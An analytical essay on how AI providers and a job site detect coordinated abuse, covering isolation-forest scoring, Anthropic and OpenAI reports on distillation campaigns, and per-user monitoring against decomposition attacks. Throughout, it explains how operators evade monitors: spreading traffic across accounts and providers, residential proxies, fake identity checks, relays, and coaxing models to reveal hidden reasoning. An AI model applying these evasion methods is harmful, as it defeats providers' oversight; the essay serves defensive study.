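Indeed, a job site that handles tens of millions of applications a week, has published more detail. Gangula, Alluri and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Job Platforms from Non-Genuine Applications Using Layered Detection and Anomaly Modeling*, describe a forest that scores each application session just before the applicant submits. It uses six features:

| Feature | Sign of automation |
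|---|---|
| Browser trust flag | Clicks do not come from a genuine browser |
| Honeypot | The visitor touches a button or field that people cannot see |
| reCAPTCHA score | Google's test for bots gives a low trust score |
| Activity per minute | High |
| Activity per hour | High |
| Time until the preview page | Less than about three seconds |

Each feature in the table is suspicious at only one extreme. A script with suspicious values therefore lies at the edge of the data, where an isolation forest works best, rather than between two groups of honest users. Prompt lengths and embeddings have no suspicious extreme, so an AI provider would find it harder to build a table like this from the text of requests.

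The forest has 200 trees and is trained on the last four weeks of traffic. Each tree uses 256,000 sessions instead of the usual 256, which should increase masking. A group of identical sessions that makes up 0.05 percent of the data has an average of 0.13 rows in a tree of 256, but 128 in a tree of 256,000. In the larger tree, these copies lengthen each other's paths by c(128), or about 8.9 cuts. If two cuts separate the group from all other sessions and the trees have no height limit, each copy scores 0.73, while a lone session in the same position would score 0.94. If the group grows to 1 percent of the data, the score falls to 0.62, which is still above 0.5, so the forest might flag the group anyway.

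Gangula and colleagues chose the settings and the threshold by maximising

F1 × (1 − P_legit)

where F1 combines precision and detection rate, and P_legit is the share of flagged sessions that later had a positive hiring outcome. They do not explain which labels they used to calculate F1, an odd gap for a system designed to work without labels.

They also compared the forest with other detectors on 10 million sessions. They call the last column a false-positive rate, but it appears to be the same share as P_legit:

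| Detector | Sessions flagged | Flagged sessions with a positive hiring outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 2.00% | 3.00% |
| Fixed rules | 1.85% | 5.16% |
| Local outlier factor | 1.68% | 6.54% |
| One-class support vector machine | 5.00% | 8.86% |

The isolation forest did best, but probably more than 3 percent of the sessions it flagged were genuine, because most honest applicants don't get the job. If one genuine application in ten has a positive outcome, and 3 percent of flagged sessions had one, then about 30 percent of the flagged sessions were genuine.

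The job site Indeed limits the harm from such mistakes by responding mildly. The live system flags about 4 percent of sessions and logs most of them without taking further action. It gives 0.83 percent of all sessions a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop programs but not people, and an applicant who solves it can continue. Six weeks after launch, suspected abuse had fallen by 10.23 percent. The honeypots and other defences contributed to this modest drop along with the forest.

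The system is not designed to find coordinated groups. Gangula and colleagues propose using links between devices, network addresses and accounts to detect campaigns in future work. The two activity rates are the strongest indicators of automation in their analysis, but an operator could lower both by spreading the applications over more accounts.

### What linked the accounts in Anthropic's first report

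Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges it reported in February 2026 to three Chinese AI companies, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek.

Anthropic describes synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing only for the DeepSeek accounts, so the clearest published example of these signals comes from about 1 percent of the exchanges. Anthropic traced these accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, the information recorded alongside the text of a request.

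Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and several routes to the model, which Anthropic says made the coordination harder to detect. Here too, metadata revealed the operator, because it matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But the variety might have helped an isolation forest detect the accounts, since accounts that differ mask one another less.

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Only a group detector can use a simultaneous switch by many accounts as evidence, but honest customers also rush to try new models. Anthropic attributes the campaign to MiniMax based on metadata and infrastructure, and says the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans.

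Payment methods and metadata are useful because an operator can't remove them by rewriting prompts. However, they may show only that two accounts share a reseller, not that they serve the same campaign. All three companies used commercial proxy services, which resell access to models through large pools of accounts. One such network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

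### Few requests per account

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger campaigns and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

For four operators, the published figures allow a rough estimate of each account's activity:

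| Operator | Period | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The Zhipu figure holds only if all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts, and the averages don't show how accounts differed. Still, none of the averages is striking. Even on the peak day, the average Alibaba account sent about as much as a small software firm might. Moonshot's accounts averaged about 39 requests a week, close to the rate in Khilar's simulated campaigns. Monitors that scored accounts one at a time almost always missed those campaigns.

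Whether Alibaba's traffic would mask itself in an isolation forest depends on its share of the data, and Anthropic does not publish its total traffic. If the service handled 300 million exchanges on the peak day, Alibaba sent 1 percent of them. With the usual 256 rows per tree, 73 percent of trees would contain two or more of Alibaba's exchanges, enough for masking to begin. With 3 billion exchanges, only 2.8 percent of trees would. A provider could also change the amount of masking by scoring accounts instead of exchanges. In a table of a million accounts, Alibaba's 3,500 would be 0.35 percent of the rows, and about 23 percent of trees would contain two or more.

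Alibaba's software added the same prompt to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. This reasoning is valuable for training because it shows how the model reached an answer. A plain text search for the prompt would find all of these requests, however many there were, so masking would not matter. Anthropic does not say whether it found the accounts this way. The search would stop working if the operator varied the wording, and the provider would then need embeddings and a group detector.

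The accounts themselves had fewer links to one another. One pool of nearly 5,000 used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections, so each account could have its own card number and an IP address that looked like a private household's. When Anthropic banned this pool, the traffic quickly moved to another one. This resembles the response that Khilar's proposed slowdown test is meant to detect, and suggests that one operator controlled both pools. But some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the campaign's boundaries did not match those of the pools.

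Other misuse can follow the same pattern. Anthropic banned an operation that ran a network of fake dating apps and used many throwaway organisations on Anthropic's platform. Most of the operation's accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic notes that its general measures against account abuse often catch such accounts. These measures do not depend on recognising the fraud in the text.

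### Relays that send real users' requests

Moonshot's almost 300,000 requests differed from Alibaba's because ordinary customers had written them. According to Anthropic, these customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, but Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

A relay removes much of the similarity that exposes other campaigns. The operator doesn't need a template, because thousands of customers supply prompts on whatever subjects interest them. Khilar's group monitors missed nearly all simulated campaigns of this kind, even though those campaigns favoured useful topics, which a relay that forwards everything need not do. An isolation forest is no more likely to detect a relay, since a forwarded request for help with a spreadsheet looks like any other.

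Some relays are more selective. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek forwarded requests from users of certain coding tools, so its traffic would have contained an unusual amount of programming. But an AI provider's ordinary customers include coding companies, whose traffic would look much the same. Xiaomi saved conversations from its own service and later replayed them through Claude. A replay could lose the original users' daily rhythm, for instance if a script sent a day's conversations in an hour, but Anthropic does not report such a pattern.

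Moonshot and DeepSeek also extracted Claude's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers have little reason to do. Claude's API returns a coded reference to this reasoning, which later requests can use to continue the work. The operators saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into readable text. A provider could look for references that appear in sessions where they did not originate. This check would work on a single request from a single account, so neither masking nor the number of accounts would affect it. However, an operator who needs only the visible answers can skip the extraction.

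A company that trains on a model's answers may not have any accounts with the provider. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from outside vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that log their users' exchanges. Those users sent the requests for their own purposes, and the misuse happened after the answers had left the service, so even a perfect monitor could not find SenseTime's distillation in the requests. Anthropic also says that MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company, and infers that the purpose was to collect exchanges.

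### OpenAI's case and campaigns across several providers

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators got the models to reproduce this reasoning by manipulating exchanges with them, not by breaking the encryption or entering a database.

*ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified over 15,000 accounts in an extraction campaign. The activity began at a low volume in early July and grew until OpenAI disrupted it on 28 July. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts, which presumably covers only part of the campaign. That averages four requests per account, too few for a monitor to learn much about any one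 account. The manipulation may have been easier to recognise, since it had to make the model do something unusual.

If a monitor had compared the last week of July with the previous four weeks, its reference data would have included some of the campaign's own requests. The early volume was low, so this may have hidden little, but the effect would have grown if OpenAI had taken longer to act.

OpenAI blames people linked to Moonshot for part of the campaign. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for this. However, a provider can have good evidence that accounts were coordinated without knowing who operated them.

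Each provider also sees only its own traffic. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) of spreading their distillation campaigns across several providers and platforms so that no single one would detect them. The companies' software could also switch to another route automatically when a provider blocked one.

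Splitting a campaign across providers has opposite effects on the two kinds of detector. If a campaign that would make up 8 percent of one provider's requests is divided equally among four providers of the same size, it makes up about 2 percent of the requests at each. The signal in the MMD test for traffic windows then falls to about one sixteenth, because it depends on the square of the share. In an isolation forest with 256 rows per tree, the average number of campaign requests per tree falls from 20 to 5, which reduces masking.

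The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that AI companies combine evidence from model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to reveal such campaigns. They also advise monitoring how much a customer uses a subscription relative to its price or limits, whether a new account immediately runs at maximum usage, and whether an account handles as much traffic as a large company. An isolation forest could use all three as features, and one end of each feature's range is suspicious, as with the features at Indeed. These features would help detect accounts that an operator runs at full capacity, but would do little against Moonshot's relay, which averaged six requests per account per day.

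### Watching one user over time

A provider can also collect evidence about a single user over weeks or months. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this against decomposition attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into questions that look harmless, gets answers from a strong model, and combines them using a weaker model without safeguards.

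Single questions contained little evidence of misuse. Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, had an AUC of 0.60 on single questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). After it was trained on examples of each type of attack, its AUC rose to 0.76 on single questions and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

If an attacker sends one harmful question in every 100 requests, a monitor that examines only the user's last 50 will find only harmless traffic in about half of its checks. Brown and colleagues therefore stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old they were, and had a language model judge them together. A harmless request can't displace a suspicious one just by being newer. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. With the smaller, specially trained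 Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

Mixing in harmless requests still caused many more false alarms with every classifier tested. The more requests a user sends, the more likely it is that an innocent prompt will look suspicious, and the store keeps those prompts. This is a problem for honest customers who send many requests as well as for the monitor.

The method also assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one stable identity. Brown and colleagues allowed their attacks twelve questions per task. If an operator sends each question from a different account, each account's store contains only one question from the attack, and the provider must again judge prompts one at a time. Linking the accounts through shared payments or metadata would restore the combined evidence, so these signals matter even to a monitor that reads the text.

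Brown and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tamkin and others as an example of monitoring groups of language model users instead of individuals, but do not cover groups in their own tests.

Providers can try to make identities more stable. Anthropic requires some users to verify who they are when it detects signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. As with Indeed's CAPTCHA, an honest customer can recover from a false alarm, though proving one's identity is more of a burden than solving a puzzle. Lawfare reports that resellers get around such checks with fake identity documents. If those fail, their agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the verification in person, so the account is verified under the genuine identity of someone other than its user.

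Many people who use these resellers aren't distilling anything. Lawfare lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among the customers. They may be breaking the provider's location rules, but they aren't part of a campaign. A detector that treats every account in a proxy network as a campaign account makes a mistake much like swamping, because these users share network connections and payment arrangements with the operator.

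Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to a specific organisation instead of banning them one by one. This could separate some campaigns from neighbouring accounts, but one account may serve several customers. If 90 percent of an account's requests come from students and 10 percent from a distillation campaign, a ban stops both. Blocking only the campaign's requests would spare the students, but the provider would have to recognise those requests from their text.

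### What the providers do not disclose

Anthropic says it uses classifiers, behavioural fingerprints and tools for detecting coordination across many accounts. None of the reports discussed here states whether an AI provider uses isolation forests, or gives the features, thresholds, detection rates or false-alarm rates of the monitors it mentions. Indeed's paper also has gaps, but it reports how many sessions the forest flags and what happened to some of them afterwards.

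The published cases are also selected. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel threats it has identified so far, not typical misuse. If a provider is good at finding shared payment cards, campaigns that share cards will be over-represented among those it catches. The reports therefore show which signals have worked at least once, but not how many campaigns lack those signals.

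The figures are hard to compare too. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions a campaign of over 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini, but such a total is of little use for assessing detection without the number of accounts and the period. Anthropic's figure of 3,500 accounts for Alibaba covers only the peak day, and its figure of nearly 5,000 covers only one of two pools, so neither is the size of the whole campaign.

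A large number of detected accounts may mean that a monitor works well or that there was a lot to find. If one provider catches 15,000 of 16,000 campaign accounts and another catches 15,000 of 150,000, both can truthfully report the same number, but their detection rates are 94 percent and 10 percent. To estimate its own rate, a provider could have staff run harmless test campaigns through accounts that the monitoring team doesn't know about, then count how many of those accounts the team finds. The result would apply only to campaigns similar to the tests, but it would include misses, which a list of caught campaigns leaves out.
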